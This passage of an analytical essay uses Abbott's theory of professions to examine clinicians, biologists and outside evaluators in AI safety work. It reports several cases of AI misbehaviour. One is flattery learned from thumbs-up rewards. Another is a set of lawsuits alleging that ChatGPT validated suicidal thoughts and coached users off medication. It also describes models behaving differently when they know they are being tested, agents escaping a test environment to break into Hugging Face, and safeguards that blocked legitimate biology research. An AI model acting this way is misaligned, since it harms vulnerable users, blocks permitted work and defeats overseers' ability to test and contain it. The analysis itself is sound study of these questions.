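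The trial was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had relied partly on thumbs-up ratings both to train the update and to judge it. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to win it in a trial too, whether or not its advice is any good, so the favourable result could have been caused by the model's flattery.

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to acting on testers' impressions even when A/B tests looked good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight in the final decision. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy and let volunteers try some updates early.

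These changes raised the testers' standing but did not give them a veto, and may shrink their part of the work over time. Once a company has an automated test for sycophancy, any engineer can run it. The testers are left with the faults that nobody has named yet, for which they have the least evidence to show a sceptical manager. OpenAI describes their skill as partly "judgment and taste", which is close to what Abbott thought made outsiders doubt an expert.

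The manager's position can also be defended. This episode became famous because the testers were right. OpenAI has not said how often testers dislike a model that turns out to be harmless, and if that happens before most launches, their unease is weak evidence of a problem. The shelving of GPT-6.1 does not settle the matter. Deception was on the list of blocking faults, as OpenAI had promised, but that model's faults had appeared in tests, so the decision did not depend on testers' unease.

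### Deaths and lawsuits

OpenAI wrote after the rollback that people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Later in 2025, Matt and Maria Raine sued the company after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports their allegation that ChatGPT had validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that, if anything could be said to have caused his death, Adam's misuse of the product had contributed.

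By October 2026 people had filed at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. The *Journal* linked long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting. These links do not prove that the conversations caused the deaths. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) describes three more suits that month. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. In the other two, the plaintiffs say months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic.

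The dispute over what to call these events fits Abbott's theory. The families' lawyers mostly argue that ChatGPT was a defective product, so the remedy is damages and a safer design. OpenAI's lawyers in the Raine case described misuse, which shifts the fault to the user. A psychiatrist who read the same conversations might say that ChatGPT had failed to recognise an illness. OpenAI hired people to describe the events in this clinical way while its lawyers were describing them as misuse.

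### What 170 clinicians did

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) describes the clinicians' work. The company had assembled nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. Over the previous few months, more than 170 of them, all psychiatrists, psychologists or primary care practitioners, had written ideal answers to prompts about mental health, analysed the model's responses, rated the safety of answers from different models and advised on the general approach.

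The work covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among 500 million users, that would be 750,000 people. Another 0.07 per cent, with some overlap, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The rarity of these conversations is one reason a product trial is a poor way to find this kind of harm. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and some might well give a thumbs-up to an answer that confirmed a delusion.

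All the results are OpenAI's own figures. The company estimated that an update to GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4o, had reduced unsatisfactory responses in real use by 65 to 80 per cent, depending on the subject. Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 responses from the new model and older ones. They found that the new model gave 39 per cent fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in conversations about severe mental illness, 42 per cent fewer on emotional reliance and 52 per cent fewer on suicide and self-harm.

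An automated test gave a much more favourable result for severe mental illness. It rated 92 per cent of the updated model's answers acceptable, compared with 27 per cent for the GPT-5 of August 2025, which means failures fell by almost nine-tenths. The clinicians had compared the update with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had said that the August GPT-5 was already better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so the clinicians' comparison should have shown the bigger improvement.

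The two exercises may have used different conversations, which could explain some of the gap. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that the automated tests were built around cases where existing models did badly. Engineers may also have trained the model to meet OpenAI's written guidelines more closely than it met the clinicians' standards. That would be a milder form of the mistake of training a model on thumbs-up ratings and then testing it on them.

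The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable in 71 to 77 per cent of cases, a level OpenAI called "fair". Some of that agreement would have happened by chance, since two people who each approved 70 per cent of answers at random would agree 58 per cent of the time. Disagreement between clinicians is common in medicine and does not make their judgement worthless, but it leaves the company to decide what the model should learn from roughly a quarter of the cases.

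### Tests in 2026

Later work by outsiders supports OpenAI's claim of improvement, with some large exceptions. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit AI laboratory, published an evaluation based on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions from several developers. Newer models responded much better to people in obvious crisis, but still sometimes did badly when the danger was less clear, for example when a user asked for a story or a role-play about suicide.

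Transluce was independent of the developers but needed their help. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised information about how real users talk to their chatbots, which made the simulations more realistic. Both companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access so that it could study how the chatbot apps differ from the versions that outside testers normally use. Neither simulated users nor OpenAI's tests can show whether a better answer leads to fewer deaths.

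Digital Trends reports that researchers from City University of New York and King's College London also found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. However, GMJ News' *AI Chatbots Show Persistent Safety Risks in Mental Health Support, Study Finds* (2026) reports that a team applied a clinical framework to 810 chatbot conversations and found that the chatbots frequently amplified users' psychological vulnerabilities. These findings are compatible, since a model may handle an obvious crisis well and still encourage a worry it should question.

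In September 2026 OpenAI published its own test for other developers to use. *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents it as the work of more than 80 licensed experts, and extends its scope beyond emergencies to everyday stress and difficult relationships. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental*, two specialists independently wrote criteria for a good answer in each of 1,215 invented conversations, and a third reviewed them. Each helpful or harmful behaviour is worth between minus 10 and 10 points, depending on its clinical importance.

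OpenAI also consulted 44 adults who had used AI for emotional support, but only about non-acute conversations. The paper concluded that these users' views could add to clinical guidance but not replace it. Clinicians thus kept the acute cases to themselves and shared the milder ones with laypeople, as one would expect from Abbott's theory.

A model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the answers using the clinicians' criteria. Diario TI objects that OpenAI designed the test, picked the grader and published the results, so the scores are no substitute for independent clinical validation. Outsiders can at least use the written criteria to see what the company counts as a good answer and to repeat the test with another grader.

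A single score can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. *Making Medical AI Benchmarks Clinically Interpretable* (2026), a paper in *BMJ Mental Health*, examined HealthBench, an earlier OpenAI test with 5,000 health conversations, and identified 332 about mental health. More than a quarter of those concerned postnatal depression, while 4.5 per cent (about fifteen) concerned a suicidal crisis and 0.9 per cent (three) psychosis. A model could fail all three psychosis conversations without much effect on its average. The paper recommends reporting results separately for each kind of problem and comparing them with human experts' performance.

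### The council and "adult mode"

OpenAI had meanwhile set up a second group of advisers. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (14 October 2025) says the council will advise the company, ask it questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. Most of the listed members are researchers in psychology, child development or computing. The only medical doctor listed began as a paediatrician and went on to run a health foundation. Critics noticed that the council had no suicide prevention expert, and one news report was headlined *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*.

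Individual members had already advised on which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and their comments changed the tone of the messages. But OpenAI made clear in the announcement that it was still in charge: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

The council's first public test was a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Sam Altman announced this "adult mode" on the day OpenAI introduced the council. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the members unanimously opposed it at a briefing in January 2026. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent and that children would gain access to it. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told them it meant to go ahead.

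The fear about children was well founded. At one stage OpenAI's age-detection system misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults, and ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week. OpenAI postponed adult mode in early March and shelved it indefinitely later that month.

Accounts differ on why OpenAI retreated. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) includes the advisers among those whose objections led to the decision. Android Authority, working from the same *Financial Times* report, mentions only staff and investors. The timing suggests that the council had modest influence, because its unanimous advice in January did not stop the project. The company gave way about two months later, when people with money and technical skills were also objecting. The council may still have supplied the argument that others used.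 Staff and investors also worried about unhealthy attachment and minors, so the diagnosis seems to have spread further than the advisers' authority.

### Advice or intellectual control

The council has an advisory settlement of the plainest kind, like that of the clergy in community mental health centres.

The larger network of clinicians comes closer to having intellectual control, the authority over theory that American psychiatrists once had in psychotherapy. Clinicians write the ideal answers and the marking criteria, engineers train the model to meet them, and ChatGPT responds to the user.

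Intellectual control requires some power to say that the practice has departed from the theory, and these clinicians seem to lack it. OpenAI describes a five-step process in which it defines the problem and begins to measure it before asking outside experts to validate its definitions. Engineers then change the model and measure it again. OpenAI chooses the clinicians and decides what to do when they disagree, and executives decide on the release.

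The clinicians therefore supply much of the theory but don't control it, so their role is still better described as advisory. It is a stronger advisory role than most responsible-AI staff had, because OpenAI has built the clinicians' judgements into training. Since October 2025, its standard safety tests for new models have also included emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide. Because every new model is tested against their criteria, the clinicians can influence many decisions without attending the meetings.

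That influence may not last, however. A psychiatrist who helps write a marking scheme for MentalHealthBench turns some of her judgement into rules that a model can apply thousands of times without her. Abbott's account of workplace assimilation would predict that engineers will call her back for new or disputed problems and manage the rest themselves. The division of labour would then resemble the one between Dutch doctors and specialist nurses, except that the doctors could rely on a law to keep their share of the work.

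OpenAI's own staff on this subject have not had secure positions either. Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* reports that Andrea Vallone, who led the company's safety research on mental health, left about a year after Miles Brundage's departure in October 2024. An outside network depends on someone inside the company to pass its advice to the engineers.

### What a licence is worth

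A clinical licence gives its holder the right to treat patients, but no right to decide how a company trains a model or when it releases one. Nothing in OpenAI's accounts suggests that a psychiatrist's objection has more formal authority than an engineer's. Within the company, the licence serves mainly as evidence of competence. It also reassures the public, which is presumably why OpenAI mentions "licensed" experts in the opening line of its description of MentalHealthBench.

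The authority of company lawyers helped responsible-AI staff win disputes because ignoring the lawyers' advice carried a penalty. OpenAI faces no comparable penalty for ignoring a psychiatrist, unless a court decides that ChatGPT has been doing work reserved for doctors.

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old man from Washington state, is asking a Californian court for something close to that. Cotidianul's *Sfaturi medicale de la ChatGPT* describes his allegation that ChatGPT helped him choose drugs and doses, and told him he had every right to refuse a medicine his doctor had prescribed. He spent several weeks in psychiatric care in 2025. His lawyers argue that ChatGPT broke California's law against practising medicine without a licence. They say it also told him at times to follow his doctor's instructions.

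OpenAI replied that its terms of use describe ChatGPT as not intended for diagnosis or treatment, though people use it for health information and the company tries to make that information reliable. Lebanon24's *تشات جي بي تي في مواجهة القضاء* takes this reply from *Newsweek*. The reply is a jurisdictional argument in Abbott's sense. The law already restricts who may provide treatment, but if ChatGPT provides only information, clinicians are consultants on the quality of a product.

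The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died in February 2026, allege that ChatGPT drew up a plan for her to come off her medication without a doctor's approval. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* explains that their lawyers noticed a difference in OpenAI's Model Spec, which treats the ban on reproducing copyrighted text as a rule that users cannot override but gives its guidance on regulated medical advice lower authority. The lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to set a hard limit and could have set one here. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model Wan used. No court has ruled on the allegations.

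A ruling for Rosenthal could strengthen clinicians' position in AI companies more than seats on a council would. But it might also lead OpenAI to make ChatGPT refuse most medical questions, and the company would then need fewer clinicians.

### The case for clinical control, and against it

The best argument for giving clinicians a deciding role is that ordinary product evidence fails for the people most at risk. They are too few to affect an average, and a dangerous answer may please them. Clinicians are trained to notice when a person's satisfaction is part of the illness, as it can be in mania. If a few psychiatrists had tested the April update, they might have described the testers' vague unease in clinical terms that product staff would have found harder to dismiss.

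Giving advisers the power to decide would also address the weakness that adult mode exposed. The company asked for their advice after making up its mind, received a unanimous answer and carried on. With that power, the advisers could have delayed the project until the age checks worked, rather than waiting for investors to lose patience.

However, clinicians know how to treat patients they can examine and see again, and their skill may not fully apply to anonymous conversations with a chatbot. They disagreed about a quarter of the answers, and the published tests measure what experts think of a response, not whether users were better off a month later. Until somebody has that evidence, a clinical veto would rest on professional opinion. Psychiatrists also could not have fixed the flattery, because the balance of reward signals caused it.

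Clinical control might also turn ordinary unhappiness into a medical matter. More than half of the conversations in MentalHealthBench are not acute. Some users want to complain about a colleague or work out what to say to a sister. A chatbot that sent all of them to a therapist would be tiresome, and useless to those who cannot afford one. Psychiatrists once used a gradient argument to bring everyday troubles under their jurisdiction, and OpenAI has invited clinicians to extend their work from emergencies to daily stress.

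These objections apply more to giving clinicians general control than to giving them a limited power to stop a release. Clinicians could block releases over risks of suicide, psychosis and mania, where the harm is gravest and their claim to expertise is strongest, and leave everyday conversation to a wider group that includes users. They would have to publish their reasons so that outsiders could judge whether they were being too cautious. A body outside OpenAI, perhaps a professional association, would also have to appoint them, because a company that picks its own clinicians can replace those who object to a release.

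## Biological weapons risk: who decides what a test result means

Nobody can run the real experiment to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A biologist judging that risk therefore has much less to go on than a psychiatrist, who can read ChatGPT's answer to a suicidal user and judge it within minutes. AI developers use substitutes, such as written exams, planning exercises and harmless laboratory work, and then somebody has to decide what the results imply about an attack that has not happened. Abbott called this kind of reasoning inference. In biological risk, biologists, machine-learning researchers and executives each do part of it.

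### From a threat scenario to a safeguard

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) describes the steps in detail. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 is for general use and blocks high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards and is available only to vetted partners.

Anthropic sets a capability threshold for each of two chemical and biological weapons threat scenarios in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing catastrophic risks. In the first, CB-1, a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known weapon that could do catastrophic damage. In the second, CB-2, a model takes the place of a world-leading specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a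 novel weapon.

Outsiders do much of the testing. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, helped develop the automated virology exams. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied unpublished data for tests of biological design and scored the results. Specialists in biological defence, including a panel from the consultancy Deloitte, tried to get dangerous help from the model, a practice developers call red-teaming. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model's cyber skills and its alignment, but Anthropic lists no government tester for biology.

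Contractors have also supplied participants. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an earlier Anthropic trial whose participants came from two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor. They had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some used only the internet, while others also used a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans. Developers call the difference between two such groups' results "uplift". The institute listed no comparable trial for the six other developers it examined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

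Even the biological exercises need people skilled at using language models. For Mythos 5, Anthropic paired biologists with such experts because it had found that a scientist working alone often gets much less from the models.

After the tests, Anthropic's subject-matter experts write up what they think the model can do and collect comments from colleagues. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, then makes the final decision. The procedure does not require the officer to be a biologist. If the officer decides that a model needs more protection, engineers add classifiers, which are programs that screen conversations and block dangerous ones, and security staff guard the model against theft.

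*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends a procedure used in aviation and nuclear power. The developer writes a structured argument that its system is safe enough, and an independent reviewer typically examines the argument before it goes to a board or a regulator. The paper also recommends that the developer name the experts it consulted about where to set its limits. In Anthropic's procedure, the review before the officer's decision is internal, and the company does not name the biologists.

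### A trial with 153 novices

Most of these tests take place on a screen or on paper, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 novices around Boston, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without their safety classifiers.

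Over eight weeks, the participants spent 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and had no teacher. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five with only the internet (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

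Because so few people finished, the researchers also pooled the results of all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range runs from AI reducing the success rate by about a quarter to more than doubling it.

A biologist reading this would probably look at where people got stuck. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and their users thought less of them in the eighth week than in the second. The biologist could conclude that practical skill is still a barrier and that chatbots do little to remove it. But more than half of the internet group grew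 cells, which experts had expected to be hard without a mentor, so the barrier may be lower than biologists have assumed.

A statistician would say that the trial was too small to justify either reassurance or alarm. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The statistician would be just as wary of the estimate of 1.4, since it comes from an unplanned analysis and its interval includes the possibility of no effect.

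A precautionary risk manager would start from the top of the interval, because the trial does not exclude a 2.6-fold increase. The models were out of date by the time the results appeared in February 2026. The participants were not determined attackers, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. But they also left out the work of obtaining materials and equipping a laboratory, and simplified some of the tasks, so a real attempt could be harder than the trial.

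These three imagined readers accept the same numbers but pick out different facts from them, as the doctor and the occupational therapist did with the woman who fell in her kitchen. They would also want different people to act next. The biologist would want more laboratory trials, the statistician would want a larger trial, and the risk manager would ask the developer to restrict the model in the meantime. The developers also have an interest in the answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, although the researchers say funders had no authority over the design.

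### "Cannot rule out"

Developers had adopted the risk manager's approach before this trial was complete. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 reported that the company could not rule out that the model would give a dangerous degree of help with such weapons, so it released the model that May with stronger safeguards. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which could operate a computer for a user, as High in biology. That level, much like CB-1, concerns help for novices. OpenAI called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It used the same reasoning a year later for GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities.

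The developer's reasoning looks like Abbott's inference by exclusion. The developer tries to rule out the worst possibility and, if it can't, acts as though that possibility were true. The closest medical comparison is chest pain, which doctors treat as a possible heart attack until tests show otherwise.

The doctor's tests usually settle the question, but a developer that adds a classifier and then sees no attack has learned very little, because such attacks are so rare that there would probably have been none anyway. The provisional diagnosis can therefore last indefinitely. Even a good trial may not end it, since the results from Hong and colleagues would not have shown whether OpenAI's caution was needed.

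A presumption of danger also makes individual test results matter less. Before testing Mythos 5, Anthropic set 0.80 as a notable score on two long virology tasks, and the model scored 0.77 on one and 0.91 on the other. On an exam with images it scored 0.56, while human experts averaged 0.22. On a third kind of test it did not reach the lower of two levels of concern. Anthropic attributed the 0.77 to shorter answers that skipped details the marking scheme rewarded, and did not consider it a real decline from earlier models.

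None of this decided the designation, because Anthropic would have classed the model as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary", given the experts' reports and the model's general strength. This default is sensible when a mistake could be catastrophic, but applying it requires little knowledge of biology and little inference, which in Abbott's terms weakens the biologists' jurisdiction over the task.

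### Replacing a specialist

Applying the novel-weapons threshold took much more inference. Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5 could do the work of a scarce expert, and the strongest evidence that it could came from an exercise in plant biology. Six biologists, each working with an expert in language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the six teams included specialists in plant disease. Two of the other three teams did better than all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The expert graders thought such plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

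Anthropic read this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but every team had the model, so the exercise cannot show whether the specialists would have won without it.

The evidence on the other side was mostly the opinion of experts who had worked with the model. They said it was good at combining published knowledge but rarely produced a new idea. It also tended to carry out plans even after identifying flaws in them, and they had to make it revise its overoptimistic timelines. In a separate trial, five teams of three wrote attack scenarios with the model's help, and reviewers found critical gaps in every scenario. Anthropic could not check in a laboratory whether any of the model's designs would work.

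Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, though it said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Buhl and colleagues would call this an "inability argument", the claim that a system is safe because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm. In a safety case, reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise, and Anthropic had used a similar presumption for CB-1. It is hard to see how Anthropic could have ruled out CB-2 on those terms, because it also said that the model might now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. The designation thus depended on how much proof Anthropic required, which test results could not determine.

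Anthropic gave less weight to impressive test scores partly because AI systems tend to do worse in real use than in tests. The company says it knows this effect best from software engineering but believes it also holds in biological research. The trial by Hong and colleagues gives this some support, since models that did well in biology exams helped novices only modestly with lab work. But the trial tested novices using models from 2025, while CB-2 is about expert teams using a much stronger model.

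Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reached the same two conclusions, partly by comparing the model with Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had counted against CB-2. Anthropic had held its judgement of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". Its assessment of the smaller Sonnet 5.5 likewise noted that the model was weaker than Opus 5.5 on most tests.

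Lawyers reason from precedent in much the same way. Reasoning this way saves a lot of work, but a mistake about the first model will carry over to later ones. The rule may also change between cases. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the company's policy, so the models in the June and September verdicts may not have been judged by quite the same standard.

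### Capability evaluation as an abstraction

Capability evaluation means measuring what a model can do and comparing the result with a threshold. It could help machine-learning researchers claim new problems, as the idea of disease helped doctors. Anthropic evaluates weapons risk and automated AI research in nearly the same way, by describing a threat, testing the model and asking whether the model could replace scarce experts. A biosecurity specialist might instead begin with pathogens, laboratories and the intentions of terrorists. But once the question is how much a model adds to the risk, people who understand models have a claim to answer it.

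*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), a philosophical paper on the limits of the field, describes safety evaluation as assessing whether a system can produce harmful outputs, such as hate speech or instructions for making dangerous chemicals. The idea is broad enough to include the work of both a chemist and a scholar of racism, who would not normally think of themselves as working on the same problem.

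AI safety researchers disagree about what their field covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They argue that many researchers would accept this definition but in practice treat AI safety as the study of catastrophes from future systems, or as a branch of safety engineering, and leave bias, privacy and misinformation at the margins. They think the boundary matters because it affects whom the public regards as an expert and who takes part in political discussions.

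Psychiatry used a gradient argument to extend its claim from severe cases to mild ones. AI safety researchers have a strong claim to the most extreme dangers, but many of them have reportedly treated the milder ones as somebody else's subject, which would not fit that pattern. They may have thought that a narrower field would be easier to recognise and fund, but that is a guess.

The broader definition would make a biologist who studies AI misuse a full member of the field. But it classifies research by its aim, so it would not settle who is competent to interpret a particular result. The biologist, the statistician and the risk manager all want to prevent an attack, but they can still disagree about what 1.4 means.

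Biologists still had a large part in assessing Mythos 5 alongside machine-learning staff. They helped write the exams, graded the exercises and supplied the criticisms on which the CB-2 judgement mainly rested. Engineers could not have replaced those criticisms with a score, and Abbott's account of the clergy implies that outside experts gain influence in this way. But the company framed the questions, and the experts rated uplift and feasibility on its standard scales. Biologists therefore had considerable control over the evidence but no say in how much was enough. Their position was stronger than that of OpenAI's well-being council, but still advisory.

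### Objections from both sides

Critics of these judgements want different things. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment on the forum LessWrong, agrees that Mythos 5.1 probably falls short of CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the human tests, their grading was subjective, and only three gave their views on chemical weapons. The reviewers estimate that in one automated test of biological design, the human participants had two to ten times the model's resources, which may have made the model look weaker than it was. The reviewers were most concerned that Anthropic had disclosed no outside check of its biological conclusions, although it had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to assess other risks.

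Anthropic's published reasoning answers some of this. The company relies on experts because it does not trust high scores in automated tests to carry over to real work, so more automation would not necessarily help. It had also run the design test on Mythos 5 a second time, with 24 hours instead of two, twice the text allowance and reports of earlier attempts to learn from. The model improved on most measures, which supports the reviewers' suspicion, although it is unclear whether the extra time or the earlier reports made the difference.

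Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists Frontier Design, which had been involved in the crop exercise, among the organisations that tested the model before release. The reviewers had asked for outside testing and also for an outside check on the conclusion the developer draws, which testing alone does not provide.

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, another LessWrong post, argues that Anthropic's thresholds do not explain what the company does. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, yet it gave Fable 5 new classifiers for advanced biological research because of the same danger. The post proposes warning levels below the main thresholds, based on how far a model removes the bottlenecks in making a weapon.

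Anthropic believes that the exact classification matters less once enough protection is in place. That is a reasonable approach to reducing risk, but outsiders can hold a company to a published threshold much more easily than to its unease about a model that falls just short of one. Warning levels based on bottlenecks would also give biologists a larger part in the reasoning, since they know which steps of the work are hard.

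Scientists who use the models have the opposite complaint, that the safeguards stop legitimate work. Anthropic admitted in June that it had chosen broad coverage over precision to launch Fable 5 sooner. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work, such as virology and toxicology, that could serve both medicine and weapons.

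Organisations can apply to Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program if the company's safeguards still hinder their research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Universities, funders and biosafety committees have long decided who may do hazardous research. Anthropic now decides which biologists may use its best models for that research, so a virologist with a doctorate, a secure laboratory and official approval for her experiments may still have to apply.

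## Outside evaluators and their access to AI developers

A few small organisations offer the kind of outside check the LessWrong reviewers wanted, and until the summer of 2026 hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of them. By October, executives of the largest developers, the US president and the governments of nearly 30 countries had endorsed independent evaluation of AI.

Outside evaluators had largely won recognition in Abbott's public arena before they had a licence, agreed training or a secure right to see the models they test. How much this recognition helped them depended on what developers would let them see and publish.

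### From testing models to inspecting companies

Evaluators may measure what a model can do, look for bad behaviour or review a developer's safety procedures, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is probably the best known. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 as part of another non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, after three years as a researcher at OpenAI. She thought a neutral organisation should develop the tests. In TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* (2024), she also says she was one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and expected to be more effective outside the company.

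METR tests AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, by giving them jobs such as writing software or finding security flaws. Its best-known measure is the length of task an agent can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that in 2026 METR studied the risk that agents at four large developers would operate in ways the company had not intended.

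Apollo Research looks for signs that a model is covertly working against its developer. Its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested, so a good result may mean only that the model recognised the test. Transluce has used simulated users in crisis to test chatbots from several developers, and it also makes software for examining what agents have done.

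Commercial evaluators are more varied. Vals AI tests how well models do the work of particular industries. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Scale AI, which mainly sells training data, became the first outside company that the US AI Safety Institute authorised to test models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* in February 2025. Scale AI could therefore be testing models made by developers who buy its data.

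Evaluators began in the workplace, by invitation, rather than with public opinion or the law, even though developers controlled access. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that the company has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests of deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity, among other things. Nnona's order of arenas fits this case better than expected, although the evaluators had entered only a small part of the workplace. They mostly saw the model and knew little about how the company had trained it or what it did inside the company.

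An attack in July 2026 gave outside evaluators a wider role. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two people from METR and one from another non-profit, Redwood Research, examine its internal records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they were first allowed two days on site and eventually had six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly below that of human researchers. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, called the investigation "not exactly a complete study". That is fair, but the public still learned far more about the attack from the investigation than it could have from an ordinary test of a model.

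### Money, staff and the fear of losing access

CNBC (2026) reported in October that METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR had announced the commitments in August, and the 2024 figure comes from its tax filing. The two figures are not quite comparable, since donors may pay out a commitment over several years. Vals AI's chief executive told CNBC that his company had grown from eight employees to roughly 30 during the year and had announced a $40 million funding round in August. Much of this funding therefore predates the chief executives' promises in September.

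METR's staff has grown more slowly than its funding. It had 20 employees in March 2024 and still fewer than 50 full-time in October 2026. Barnes, its founder, has said that it struggles to find enough researchers. No school trains people for this work, and Barnes herself previously worked at an AI developer.

Only some outside evaluators are paid by the developer they examine. METR took no money from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation. Anthropic announced in September that it would pay for staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to work inside the company and test its safeguards. It called the work urgent and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. It was also in talks with METR and other non-profits that planned to use their own funds.

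Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list other ways in which an evaluator can depend on a developer. Some of the evaluator's staff may have worked for the developer and still own shares they cannot yet sell, and others may hope for a job there. Koivula and Tlaie prefer the example of the TÜV, the German inspection bodies. After a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect boilers, so that its income did not all come from one owner.

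Pooled money would not fully remove evaluators' dependence on developers, because evaluators also need permission to come back. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." A financial auditor who loses one client can look for another, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. If two or three of them exclude an evaluator, it loses a large share of the developers it could evaluate.

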